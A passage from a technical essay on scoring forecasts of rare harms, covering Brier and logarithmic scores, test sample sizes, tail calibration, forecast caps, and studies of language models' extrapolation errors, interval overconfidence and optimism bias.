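For the same simulator, the first term is 0.0046 and the second is −0.0018, so the total penalty is 0.0028 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The second term is negative because the simulator scores slightly better in the 998 cases in 1,000 in which the loss does not happen. As p falls toward zero, the first term grows without limit, rising by 0.0046 each time p shrinks tenfold. A forecaster who states exactly zero receives an infinite penalty the first time the event happens.

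| Probability given to the loss | Brier cost | Logarithmic cost (nats) | Units lost through the choice of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (ten times too high) | 0.000324 | 0.0136 | 0 |
| 0.2% (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02% (ten times too low) | 0.000003 | 0.0028 | 1.5 |
| 0 (loss missing) | 0.000004 | infinite | 1.5 |

Under the Brier score, the penalty for overstating the probability of the loss tenfold is 100 times the penalty for understating it tenfold. The penalty for leaving the loss out altogether is only slightly larger than for understating it. The logarithmic score penalizes leaving the loss out far more than understating its probability tenfold, but it also penalizes the tenfold overstatement more than the tenfold understatement.

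A single infinite penalty would permanently ruin a forecaster's average, so Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. Test questions are also poorly suited to detecting omissions, because they name the outcome being forecast. If someone asks a simulator for the probability that a loan ends in a lawsuit, the answer can reveal underestimation, but it can't show whether the simulator would have mentioned a lawsuit unprompted.

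### How many cases a test needs

If each case has a 0.2% chance of the loss, the probability of seeing no losses in n independent cases is 0.998ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, that figure has to fall to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.998) ≈ 1,500

For a 95% chance of including at least one loss, a test needs roughly 3 divided by the probability of a loss, which is 1,500 independent cases for a 1-in-500 risk. A test with 300 questions, the size of KalshiBench, would contain no losses about 55% of the time, even if every question concerned a risk of this size. Cases that share a cause provide less information. If 1,500 loans all fall due during the same recession, they are closer to one observation of a recession than to 1,500 separate observations.

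One loss is also not enough to show that a simulator is wrong. If the simulator's 0.02% forecast were correct, 1,500 cases would still produce at least one loss about 26% of the time. A test that wrongly rejects that forecast less than 5% of the time, and detects a true rate of 0.2% at least 95% of the time, needs about 3,150 cases and should reject the forecast if there are three or more losses.

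On every case without a loss, the simulator that predicted 0.02% gets a slightly better result on both scores than the one that correctly predicted 0.2%, and a simulator that predicted zero gets a perfect result. In a test of 500 cases, each with a 0.2% chance of loss, there is a 37% chance that no loss occurs and the three simulators rank in the reverse of the correct order. A proper scoring rule guarantees only that reporting the true probability gives the best score on average, and a test of rare events may have far too few cases for scores to settle near that average.

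### What no proper score can guarantee

With enough cases, we can determine the probability of one specified loss, but some questions about extremes are harder to answer. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, considered forecasts of a quantity, such as the amount of money someone will lose. They studied properties that depend only on the tail, the part of a distribution that holds its rare, extreme outcomes. These properties include the largest possible loss and how quickly the probability falls as losses grow.

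When two distributions are mixed, each of these properties takes the larger of its two original values, however small the share of the distribution it came from. For example, if a distribution whose largest possible loss is $10,000 is mixed with a one-in-a-million share of another whose largest possible loss is $10 million, the mixture's largest possible loss is $10 million. Brehmer and Strokorb call a property with this behavior a max-functional.

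No score for reports of the largest possible loss can always give its best average to the true value alone. Suppose one did. If the largest possible loss is $10,000 under one distribution and $10 million under a second, a report of $10,000 would score better on average than a report of $10 million under the first distribution and worse under the second. When the two distributions are mixed, the difference between the average scores changes linearly with the second distribution's share, so the reports tie at some share between 0 and 1. But the largest possible loss in that mixture is $10 million, so the $10 million report should score better there, which contradicts the tie.

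Asking for the whole distribution does not remove the difficulty. Let G be the true distribution, F one with a more extreme tail, and M a mixture containing a share λ of F and the rest of G. Write S(X, Y) for the average score of forecast X when Y is true, with lower scores better. For every proper scoring rule with finite averages,

S(M, G) − S(G, G) ≤ λ / (1 − λ) × [S(G, F) − S(F, F)]

The proof uses propriety twice. If M were true, stating M would score at least as well as stating G, and if F were true, stating F would score at least as well as stating M. The average score under M is a mixture of the averages under G and F, so these two inequalities give the bound. The bracketed term is fixed, so the left side shrinks toward zero as λ does. M can therefore score almost as well as the truth even when its tail is entirely wrong.

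That result concerns a forecaster who exaggerates the tail. A similar argument applies to one who omits it. If M is true, the penalty for stating G is at most λ times the bracket, so the penalty for omitting any given catastrophe becomes negligible once its probability is small enough. This second bound may not limit the penalty under the logarithmic score, because the bracket is infinite when G rules out something that F allows.

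The theorem applies to proper scores with finite averages when the set of candidate distributions includes their mixtures. These assumptions are mild, and Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) showed in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using several scores together does not get around the result. Many quantities can still be scored. The Brier score works for the probability of losing more than a fixed sum, because that probability is an average of ones and zeros. Proper scores also exist for high quantiles, such as the amount that losses exceed in one case in 500. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result over the worst given share of outcomes, can be scored together with such a quantile. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that people usually want figures like these and use max-functionals only as a step toward them.

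Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, object that the same argument would count against using scores for ordinary forecasts, which statisticians still do. Adding a tiny share of a far-flung distribution can give a mixture any variance while barely changing its score. They see the data as the real limit, since no method can detect a component too rare to appear in the sample. This seems right for a simulator that gives a specific loss a probability of 0.2%, where the need for thousands of cases matters far more than the theorem. The theorem matters more for open-ended questions about how bad the worst outcome could be.

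### Testing only on disasters

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that evaluating forecasts only on disasters that happened, a natural response to their scarcity, makes always predicting disaster a good strategy. In the example of actions A and B, if only the cases where the loss happened are counted, a forecaster who always says 100% gets a perfect Brier score of 0. The forecaster who correctly said 0.2% gets 0.996, close to the worst possible score of 1.

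Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the problem by simulating 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise. One forecaster knew the predictable part. Another always gave the long-run average. The third, the extremist, always added 2.5 to the first forecaster's prediction.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
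| Knows the predictable part | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always gives the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the largest outcomes. In public debate, people often judge forecasters only on the largest outcomes. After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, economists who had predicted it became known for superior foresight. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after a trial over the lack of a public warning before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

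A test of consequence simulators built from incident reports has the same flaw. So does risk recall, the share of truly risky cases that a predictor flags, unless the evaluation also counts false alarms, because a simulator that flags everything has perfect recall. Grouping cases by the forecast instead of the outcome avoids this flaw. The breakdown of KalshiBench's lowest forecasts grouped them this way, so a model could not have benefited from being alarmist.

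### Giving rare outcomes more weight

Multiplying the score by a larger number whenever a disaster happens seems an easy way to emphasize disasters, but it makes a proper score improper. Suppose a developer counts the Brier score 1,000 times over when the loss in action A occurs and once when it does not. The average score is then lowest at

p = 1,000q / (1,000q + 1 − q)

When the true probability is 0.2%, a forecast of about 67% gets the best expected score. A simulator trained on this score would therefore learn to describe a one-in-500 risk as more likely than not.

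A sound alternative is to attach the weights to the questions. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) evaluates a forecast of a quantity by adding up the Brier scores for the claims that the result will stay below each possible threshold. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) used CRPS and found that more capable models made worse long-range forecasts. The threshold-weighted version of CRPS gives some thresholds, such as very large losses, more weight than others. Those weights are the same whatever happens, so forecasters gain nothing by exaggerating and the score stays proper. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues advise that the person using the forecasts, not the forecaster, should choose the weights.

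Weighting keeps thousands of ordinary questions from outweighing a few about serious harm, but it can't supply missing evidence. Multiplying every score on the 0.2% loss by 1,000 turns a penalty of 0.000003 into 0.003, but it also multiplies the random variation by 1,000, so telling two forecasters apart takes just as many cases. For that task, Lerch and colleagues find a theoretical reason to prefer the unweighted logarithmic score. The difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores measures how much more probable one made the observed data than the other did. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a test based on that difference is the most powerful way to choose between two fully specified forecasts.

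### Counting expected and actual events

A more direct check compares the number of extreme events with the number that the forecasts implied. Allen and colleagues make this one half of their definition of tail calibration. For a chosen high threshold, they compute the occurrence ratio:

occurrence ratio = events above the threshold / sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding it

A ratio above 1 means the forecasts were too low. If a simulator gives the loss in action A a probability of 0.02% in each of 10,000 cases, its forecasts imply two losses. About 20 will happen, so the ratio is 10. Unlike the Brier score, the ratio shows a tenfold error as tenfold however small the probabilities are. It can also be calculated for a group of low forecasts about different events, and is 3.6 for Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts below 10% in KalshiBench.

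The other half of the definition, severity, requires that the amounts by which cases exceed the threshold follow the forecast distribution. A simulator might correctly give a 0.2% chance of losing more than $10,000, but predict that such losses would be around $12,000 when they are really closer to $100,000. Its advice would be dangerous even though its occurrence ratio would be close to 1.

Calibration in the tail has to be checked separately from calibration over all outcomes. Allen and colleagues construct a forecaster that passes the standard check over all outcomes but fails in the tail, and another that fails the standard check but is calibrated in the tail.

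Like calibration in general, the occurrence ratio can look right when individual forecasts are wrong. A simulator that assigns every case a 0.2% risk has a ratio of 1 even if half the cases carry a 0.4% risk and the other half none. Allen and colleagues suggest grouping cases by information available beforehand and checking each group, which leaves fewer events in each. A higher threshold restricts the check to truly extreme outcomes but also leaves fewer of them to count. Even with 1,500 cases and perfectly calibrated forecasts of 0.2%, there will often be anywhere from one to six losses, so the ratio could be anything from 0.3 to 2.

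### Scoring the decisions

Since the forecast is meant to guide a choice of action, one could score a simulator by how much value users lose when they follow it. In the example, a user given any probability below about 0.05% chooses action A and loses 1.5 units, while a user given a higher probability chooses B and loses nothing. This score is proper, because acting on the true probability always selects the better action. But it gives forecasts of 0.2% and 90% the same result, and a user with other options or stakes would need a different threshold.

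Averaging over many users with different thresholds shows where the Brier score's weakness comes from. Imagine that each user can pay a price t for complete protection against a harm that would cost 1. A user pays if the stated probability is higher than t. When the stated probability p is below the true probability q, users with prices between p and q wrongly go unprotected, and each loses q − t on average. If prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the total is

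∫ (q − t) dt, from p to q, = (q − p)² / 2

Suppose users take a precaution whenever the forecast probability of a harm exceeds their threshold, and their thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If the harm is counted as 1, their average loss from a forecasting error is half what the error adds to the expected Brier score. The Brier score therefore gives decisions with a threshold near 50% the same weight as decisions with a threshold near 0.1%. If a simulator forecasts 0.02% and the true probability is 0.2%, only the 0.18% of users whose thresholds lie between those values choose wrongly. If every user's threshold is 0.05%, they all choose wrongly.

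If prices are instead spread evenly over orders of magnitude, those between 0.01% and 0.1% are as common as those between 1% and 10%. Each price t then has weight 1/t, and the total is q ln(q/p) − (q − p). In the example, this total is 0.0028, the same as the penalty under the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score is therefore the better of the two for a simulator whose users face many decisions about small risks.

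Scoring decisions does not reduce the number of cases needed either. Over 1,000 decisions, a user who always picks A finishes on average about 1,500 units behind one who always picks B. But there is a 13.5% chance that no loss occurs, in which case the user who picks A finishes 500 units ahead and the simulator that recommended A looks better.

### What a cap does to a 0.2% event

Some developers of forecasting bots guard against extreme errors by capping forecasts at a set minimum and maximum. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) lists caps among the habits of "most winners" in its bot tournaments, but the fuller account in *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 38% of winners used them in the fall 2025 season. Caps were more common among the top 15 (47%) than in the lower half of the winners (29%), and capping correlated with a winner's score at 0.48.

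That advantage did not reappear the following season. In Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best?*, a survey of bot makers from spring 2026, the correlation across 41 bots was −0.03. Bots that pushed their forecasts toward the extremes did somewhat worse, with a correlation of −0.30, but no result in the survey stayed significant after adjusting for the 33 features it tested. Both surveys are small, and prize winners were much more likely than others to answer the second one.

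A cap on forecasts might help in a tournament that uses logarithmic scoring. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by 0.009 if the forecast is right and lowers it by 2.3 if it is wrong, so the bolder forecast improves the expected score only if such forecasts are wrong less than about once in 255 times. A bot may misread questions more often than that. One developer quoted in Metaculus' *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers* lost 90 points because the bot had not been told to assume that the event hadn't happened yet. If a bot misreads questions more often than the events occur, a forecast of 0.2% is too confident whatever the true risk is.

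Capping does more harm in a consequence simulator. A 1% minimum raises a correct forecast of 0.2% fivefold, yet worsens the Brier score by only 0.00006 and the log score by 0.005 nats. It also raises a one-in-a-million risk to 1%. Action A's estimated value is then about −9 in both cases, but at a one-in-a-million risk its true value is almost +1, which makes it better than B. If a simulator lists ten separate remote harms, their capped probabilities add up to 10%.

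A cap can even make the more dangerous action look better. Suppose B also carries a risk of losing 1,000 units, but with a probability of one in a million. A is then 2,000 times as likely as B to end in the loss, and B is the better choice by about 1.5 units. Capping raises both forecasts of the loss to 1%, so the difference in risk no longer affects the comparison. A's estimated value becomes −9.01 and B's becomes −9.505, which makes A look better by about half a unit. The cap also has no effect if the simulator leaves out the loss, because there is no forecast to raise.

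## Forecasts of extreme outcomes

Many harms vary in size, such as the number of people an outbreak infects or the amount someone's savings fall. A forecaster can describe the possible sizes with quantiles. The 90% quantile is the level that the outcome has a 90% chance of not exceeding, so outcomes should exceed it in about 10% of cases. If they exceed a forecaster's 90% quantiles in 30% of cases, the forecasts understate the chance of high outcomes.

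### Scoring a whole range of outcomes

The usual score for a single quantile is the pinball loss. If q is the stated quantile at level τ (0.9 for the 90% quantile) and y is the outcome, the loss is

(1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is at or below q

τ × (y − q) if y is above q

A lower pinball loss is better. At the 90% level, each unit by which the outcome exceeds the quantile adds nine times as much to the loss as each unit by which it falls short. The CRPS, the sum of Brier scores over all thresholds, is also twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) shows that a few quantiles approximate the CRPS well.

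Suppose an outbreak now produces 100 cases a week, and in three months the weekly count is equally likely to be 100 or 1,000. The table gives the average scores of four invented forecasts.

| Forecast | 90% quantile | Pinball loss at 90% | CRPS | Brier score for "more than 500 cases" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 50% on 100, 50% on 1,000 | 1,000 | 45 | 225 | 0.25 |
| Skeptical: 80% on 100, 20% on 1,000 | 1,000 | 45 | 306 | 0.34 |
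| Surge omitted: 100% on 100 | 100 | 405 | 450 | 0.50 |
| Extrapolated: 50% on 100, 50% on 10,000 | 10,000 | 945 | 2,475 | 0.25 |

The extrapolated forecast gives exactly the right probability of more than 500 cases, so no forecast can beat its average Brier score on that question. But it has by far the worst CRPS, because its high scenario is ten times too high. The CRPS penalizes leaving out the surge less than a fifth as much as exaggerating it tenfold, whereas a forecast that left it out would get an infinite logarithmic score if the surge came. Bracher and colleagues suggest the logarithmic score for settings where a single misguided forecast has severe consequences.

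### More capable models in a strategy game

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger found that these two kinds of score can rank language models in opposite orders. They used a benchmark based on the strategy game *Freeciv*, which Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) describe in *ForecastBench-Sim*. Each model reads a report on a game at turn 60, including how each civilization's treasury, territory and cities have grown. It then forecasts the value of a quantity 30 to 210 turns later by giving five quantiles, from 10% to 90%. The nine models that Lee and colleagues examined most closely made almost no mistakes on questions about turn 60, so they could read the reports.

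Merrill and colleagues ranked 28 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, by an index that combines results from many capability tests, and compared this ranking with the models' ranking by forecasting score. A rank correlation of +1 would mean that more capable models always forecast better, and −1 that they always forecast worse. The correlation was −0.42 for the CRPS at the longest horizon and +0.45 for Brier scores on yes-or-no questions about the same games.

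The format of the questions did not cause the difference. For the four quantities that often fall during a game, the researchers used the quantile forecasts to calculate the probability of exceeding a middling value. Brier scores for those probabilities had a correlation of +0.50 with capability, while the CRPS of the same forecasts had a correlation of −0.51. Better Brier scores were not always good, though. At the longest horizon, the nine models averaged 0.264, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

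Merrill and colleagues attribute the poor CRPS to extrapolation. More capable models detect growth more precisely and raise their upper quantiles to follow it, but then the growth reverses. The correlations at the longest horizon fit this account. They were negative, from −0.10 to −0.46, for the four quantities that can collapse (treasury, territory, population and number of cities) and positive for the two that are protected from collapse (technologies and overall score). But treasuries ended more than 40% below their peak in 91% of cases, so on this quantity the models underrated a common outcome rather than a rare one.

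The result does not depend on near-duplicate models. The correlation was negative in all 10,000 random selections of one model from each of 16 release lines. The evidence is weaker on the number of games, because the 330 or so questions at each horizon come from 11 games and the confidence intervals account for a different selection of models but not of games.

### Epidemics that stop growing

To isolate the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics with a standard model that divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. Each day,

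new infections = β × S × I / N

where S is the number of susceptible people, I the number infected, N the population and β the transmission rate. Cases grow almost exponentially at first and then slow as susceptible people run out. Each simulation also cut transmission by 30% to 70% at some later date. The language models saw 60 days of rising case numbers, with no label, and forecast up to 210 days ahead.

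If each infected person initially infects two others and recovers after about ten days, cases double roughly every week. Extending that early trend for thirty weeks would multiply cases about a billion times, which is impossible in a simulated population of at most a million. More capable models tended to forecast these epidemics less accurately, with a correlation of −0.57 between capability and accuracy.

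As a control, Merrill and colleagues used series that grew in a straight line and then dropped suddenly. More capable models did no worse on these. The reported correlations between capability and performance range from none to +0.59, and a version with a permanent drop gave +0.70. A sudden break is therefore not enough to make more capable models do worse, which seems to require accelerating growth as well. The researchers did not test accelerating growth that never breaks.

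The comparison across 28 models does not show which aspect of capability matters, so the researchers also compared four versions of Llama 3.1. Two had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and two had 405 billion. At each size, one was a base model, which only continues text, and the other had been post-trained as an assistant. Each model continued each of the same 100 epidemics and 100 straight-line series ten times. The table shows the median CRPS at 210 days.

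| Model | Epidemics | Straight-line growth without a break |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, base | 190 | 5.3 |
| 70 billion, post-trained | 230 | 6.4 |
| 405 billion, base | 680 | 5.4 |
| 405 billion, post-trained | 23,000 | 5.4 |

Larger size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and together they made them much worse than either did alone. Post-training increased the CRPS, a measure of forecast error, at least tenfold on 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. Post-training includes RLHF and several other steps, so the experiment can't show which step made the forecasts worse. At 16 days ahead, the typical epidemic forecast was about equally accurate in all four versions.

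### Measles, COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation

The best real-world evidence comes from measles in the United States before the vaccine. Merrill and colleagues used 1,339 records, each covering one state in one season between 1928 and 1962. They included every season with enough data and a peak above 50 cases, rather than only severe ones. The correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.40 at 16 weeks and −0.41 at 20 weeks. This result is somewhat fragile, since removing the three Mistral models shrinks the 16-week correlation to −0.20, which chance could easily explain.

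Brier scores on the same measles forecasts favored the more capable models at all nine thresholds tested, up to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes. The researchers recommend computing Brier scores at several high thresholds if the CRPS is not available, but those thresholds would have to be higher than almost all actual outcomes, because the heavily penalized forecasts were also that high.

The reversal also appeared in 60 national COVID-19 series (−0.49), in house prices for 19 metropolitan areas and in 12 episodes of hyperinflation. The researchers chose these cases because a break had already occurred, so the results can't show how often models fail this way in ordinary use. For seasonal influenza, there was no clear relationship between capability and accuracy.

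Telling models what the numbers represented removed the reversal for COVID-19, weakened it for measles, house prices and the simulated epidemics, and had no effect on it for hyperinflation. When asked what had been happening in each country's economy, four models identified the inflation crisis in 46 of 48 cases, so ignorance of history does not explain the hyperinflation result. In one hyperinflation forecast, a model mentioned that prices might stabilize, then discarded the idea and extended the trend. A consequence simulator could likewise describe a turning point in its explanation without allowing for it in its numerical forecast.

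Most of these tests on real data ran the models with minimal reasoning. Merrill and colleagues gave three of the strongest models more reasoning on a set of measles forecasts, and the models' long-range accuracy barely changed.

### Overstated growth and understated collapse

More capable models set their 90% quantiles higher, while the share of outcomes below their 10% quantiles showed no clear trend. When high values are harmful, as in an epidemic, greater capability therefore moved forecasts toward overstating the extreme rather than neglecting it. The models underweighted the chance that growth would end.

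That difference between models is separate from the average level of their forecasts. The next table shows how often outcomes fell below the stated quantiles, averaged over the models. The figures for the games cover the four quantities that can collapse.

| Outcomes below the stated | If calibrated | Games, longest horizon | Measles, 16 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% quantile | 90% | 61% | 21% |
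| Median | 50% | 44% | 10% |

Measles outcomes exceeded the forecasts' 90% quantile 79% of the time, so most of these forecasts understated the outbreak. More capable models understated it less often, with a correlation of +0.54 between capability and the share of outcomes below the 90% quantile. But their average continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) was worse because a minority of forecasts were far too high. At 20 weeks, five models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases.

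Low outcomes are the harmful ones for a treasury. Lee and colleagues report that at the two longest horizons, about half of the outcomes fell below the models' 10% quantiles, compared with the 10% expected from well-calibrated forecasts. In this case, the models neglected a bad outcome by failing to expect a break in the trend. A model that extrapolates trends too strongly will overestimate the danger when the trend is harmful and underestimate it when the trend is favorable, as with an investment that has risen every year.

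The penalty for overshooting also depends on the scale used for scoring. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, point out that scoring raw case counts penalizes overestimating a growth rate more than underestimating it by the same amount. If 1,000 cases occur, a forecast of 10,000 is off by 9,000 and a forecast of 100 by only 900, although both are wrong by a factor of ten. Taking logarithms before scoring makes the two errors equal. In the invented outbreak, the extrapolated forecast and the one that omits the surge would then both score 1.15, instead of differing more than fivefold.

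When Bosse and colleagues scored forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub on a logarithmic scale, missed upswings counted for more, missed downturns counted for less, and the ranking of the models changed. The reversal that Merrill and colleagues found may therefore be partly due to scoring raw quantities. Neither scale is correct for every purpose, since having too many hospital beds has different consequences from having too few.

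None of these forecasts extends very far into the tail. An outcome has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding the 90% quantile, so a model could estimate that quantile perfectly and still ignore a one-in-500 disaster.

### Intervals that are too narrow

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 questions about figures in the news, such as the annual shortfall in silver supply or the number of deaths in an air crash. The models could search an archive of earlier news, and for each question they had to give a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 79.1% of true values inside its ranges, and DeepSeek v3.2 did worst, with 61.5%.

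Newer models generally did better than their predecessors from the same company, which is evidence against a general rule that more capable models are worse at describing uncertainty. The results on epidemics are consistent with this, because most news questions don't require a long extrapolation of accelerating growth. More reasoning also helped some models. Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort when it had background information but no search tool.

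Coverage fell as the true values grew larger. Most models captured more than 80% of true values between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. Some of that drop could come from grouping questions by their answers, which puts more of the unexpectedly high results in the top group. Even a calibrated forecaster would miss more of those. The grouping does not affect the overall shortfall in coverage, which is clear evidence of overconfidence. The shortfall is not evidence that models neglect harm, however, because coverage counts misses above and below the range in the same way.

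Qin and Andriushchenko also asked three models for 80% and 95% ranges. The models widened their ranges as the requested level rose, but not by enough, and the shortfall was greatest at 95%. If that pattern continues at higher levels, ranges meant to miss only one outcome in 500 would miss far more.

### Improbable and impossible events

A consequence simulator can also express uncertainty through rollouts, without stating any number. It writes each rollout by repeatedly drawing the next word, or part of a word, from a set of probabilities. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of these steps:

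P(sentence) = P(word 1) × P(word 2 given word 1) × …

An unlikely event can enter a rollout only if the model samples the words that describe it. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested whether language models assign higher probabilities to sentences describing unlikely events than to ones describing impossible events. The sentences in each pair differ by one word. In one pair, an explorer gives a car a parking ticket in the unlikely sentence, and a brake gives it the ticket in the impossible one.

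Models could usually pick out the possible event when it was also typical, such as a doctor discovering a cure, but they did much worse when it was unusual. In the hardest pairs, such as the parking ticket example, the possible word has little to do with the topic and the impossible one is closely related to it. Every model scored at or below chance on these pairs, in both English and Mandarin.

In the Pythia family, which ranges from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, no model, whatever its size, scored above chance on the hardest English pairs at any point in training. A statistical analysis of the English results showed that performance was affected by how the word related to the topic, how typical the event was and how common the word was.

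These findings are weak evidence about the probabilities a model states when asked for a forecast. The probability a model assigns to a sentence measures how likely the text is, not how often the event happens. A rare word lowers it even if the event is common, and an event that people can describe in many ways has its probability split among the wordings. A model might assign the sentence about the brake a higher probability and still answer correctly when asked whether a brake can issue a ticket. Michaelov and colleagues tested only base models and only one kind of impossibility, in which an object does something that requires a living being. Each comparison used 154 pairs in English or 57 in Mandarin.

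The results are more relevant to sampling. If word probabilities favor whatever usually accompanies a topic, rollouts may contain familiar harms too often and unfamiliar ones too rarely. A simulator asked about a loan between brothers might readily produce a lawsuit, because lawsuits are often mentioned with loans, but seldom the breakdown of the lender's marriage. Testing this would require comparing how often each harm occurs in a post-trained model's rollouts and in real life, which Michaelov and colleagues did not set out to do.

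## Optimism: whether bad outcomes are rated less likely than good ones

Optimism skews forecasts toward welcome outcomes, whereas extrapolation errors skew them toward the current trend, welcome or not. A forecaster can be optimistic without being overconfident, for example by giving new restaurants a 65% chance of closing within five years in a city where 80% do. The forecaster in the first reliability table was overconfident but not optimistic, because its 1% forecasts were too low for both disasters and windfalls. Optimism and overconfidence both lower forecasts of rare harms, so distinguishing them requires comparing those forecasts with forecasts of equally rare windfalls.

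### The inverted-pair method

An early test, in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), compared how likely a model rated good and bad situations for itself and for someone else, a question that suits people better than software. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, instead wrote 60 short scenarios about exams, small businesses, health habits and similar matters. In one, a student has attended most classes before a final exam, but some topics still feel unfamiliar. They ask a model for the chance that the student passes and, in a separate query, for the chance that the student does not pass. Exactly one of these must happen, so the answers should add up to 100. Their measure of bias, which they call Skew, is the departure from 100:

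Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

A positive Skew indicates optimism and a negative one pessimism. Of 16 models, 14 were optimistic, with Skews from +4.2 points for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), although the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1. Across 17 models and six languages, Skew varied 4.7 times as much between models as between languages.

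The bias disappeared in every model on 15 further questions that stated the relevant rate, such as a graduate program's 25% admission rate. This suggests that a reliable base rate makes a model's answers more consistent, although a model can easily copy a figure from the question.

### Why a positive Skew is not optimism

Success and failure are interchangeable in the formula. A model has a Skew of +10 whether it gives success 80% and failure 30% or the reverse. Cho and Koshiyama's opening example, a startup with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, has a Skew of −15 and would count as pessimistic.

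Suppose the true chance of success is *t* percent, and a model adds *a* percentage points to the true probability of any event it is asked about. It then adds *b* more points if the event is welcome or subtracts *b* if it is unwelcome, so *b* measures its optimism.

P(success) = t + a + b

P(failure) = (100 − t) + a − b

Skew = 2a

The optimism cancels, leaving only the tendency to overstate the named event. People have a related habit of agreeing with whatever a question asserts, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Not all models share it. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found a lean toward "no" in English, while *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some models strongly inclined to "yes" and others to "no".

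Cho and Koshiyama also published the average answers to each question for six models, from a smaller set of runs.

| Model | Average chance of success | Average chance of failure | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 |
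| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 |

Four of the six models rated failure more likely than success, though three of those four were classed as optimistic. Haiku and Gemini Pro rated failure more likely by a wider margin than Sonnet, which was classed as pessimistic. The scenarios are invented and nobody knows how often such plans fail, so these ratings don't show that any of the three is pessimistic.

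A positive Skew still matters to someone seeking advice. GPT-5.4's estimate of success was 54.2% when asked about success, but its answers about failure implied only 44.5%. Someone who asks whether a plan will work therefore gets an estimate of success about ten points higher than someone who asks whether it will fail. A developer who asks a simulator only for the chance of success always gets the higher estimate.

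*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures this kind of inconsistency as the profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting it. If a model gives success and failure a 55% chance each, a bettor can sell it a bet on each outcome that pays $1, collect $1.10 in total, and pay out exactly $1 whatever happens. In forecasts of stock returns by 15 models, the guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The more consistent models were usually more accurate, but a forecaster can be consistent and still wrong, for example by being certain that every stock will rise by 150%. Asking GPT-OSS-120B about an event and its opposite in the same query reduced the inconsistency, and asking about all 14 related events together nearly eliminated it.

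### Warnings and post-training

Cho and Koshiyama also warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to overrate good outcomes and underrate bad ones. Its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, which they describe as about a third of its +10.0 Skew. But Skew adds the estimates of success and failure, so if that average covers both questions equally, the Skew fell by about 7 points. The test also can't show whether the warning worked, because a model that followed it perfectly would lower its estimates of success and raise its estimates of failure by the same amount, leaving its Skew unchanged.

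To study post-training, they compared 11 base models with the chat versions built from them.

| Family | Pairs | Change in Skew after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5 | −5.6 to −16.2 |
| Llama | 4 | +15.2 to +40.9 |
| Gemma | 1 | +53.5 |
| Mistral | 1 | −2.8 |

After post-training, Qwen3-14B went from +16.1 to −0.1, close to perfect consistency, while Llama-3.1-70B went from −3.1 to +12.2. Qwen3-1.7B started below zero and moved further below it. These effects are large, and within each of the two main families, every pair moved in the same direction. But they measure changes in the tendency to overstate the probability of the named event, so they don't show that post-training makes Llama models optimistic or Qwen models pessimistic.

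Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Llama's training rewarded helpfulness and Qwen's put more weight on truthfulness, but they have not tested this. Their results can't separate the effect of RLHF from the effects of the other post-training steps, and neither can the Llama comparison in *Is Capability a Liability?*. Two of the four Llama base models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time.

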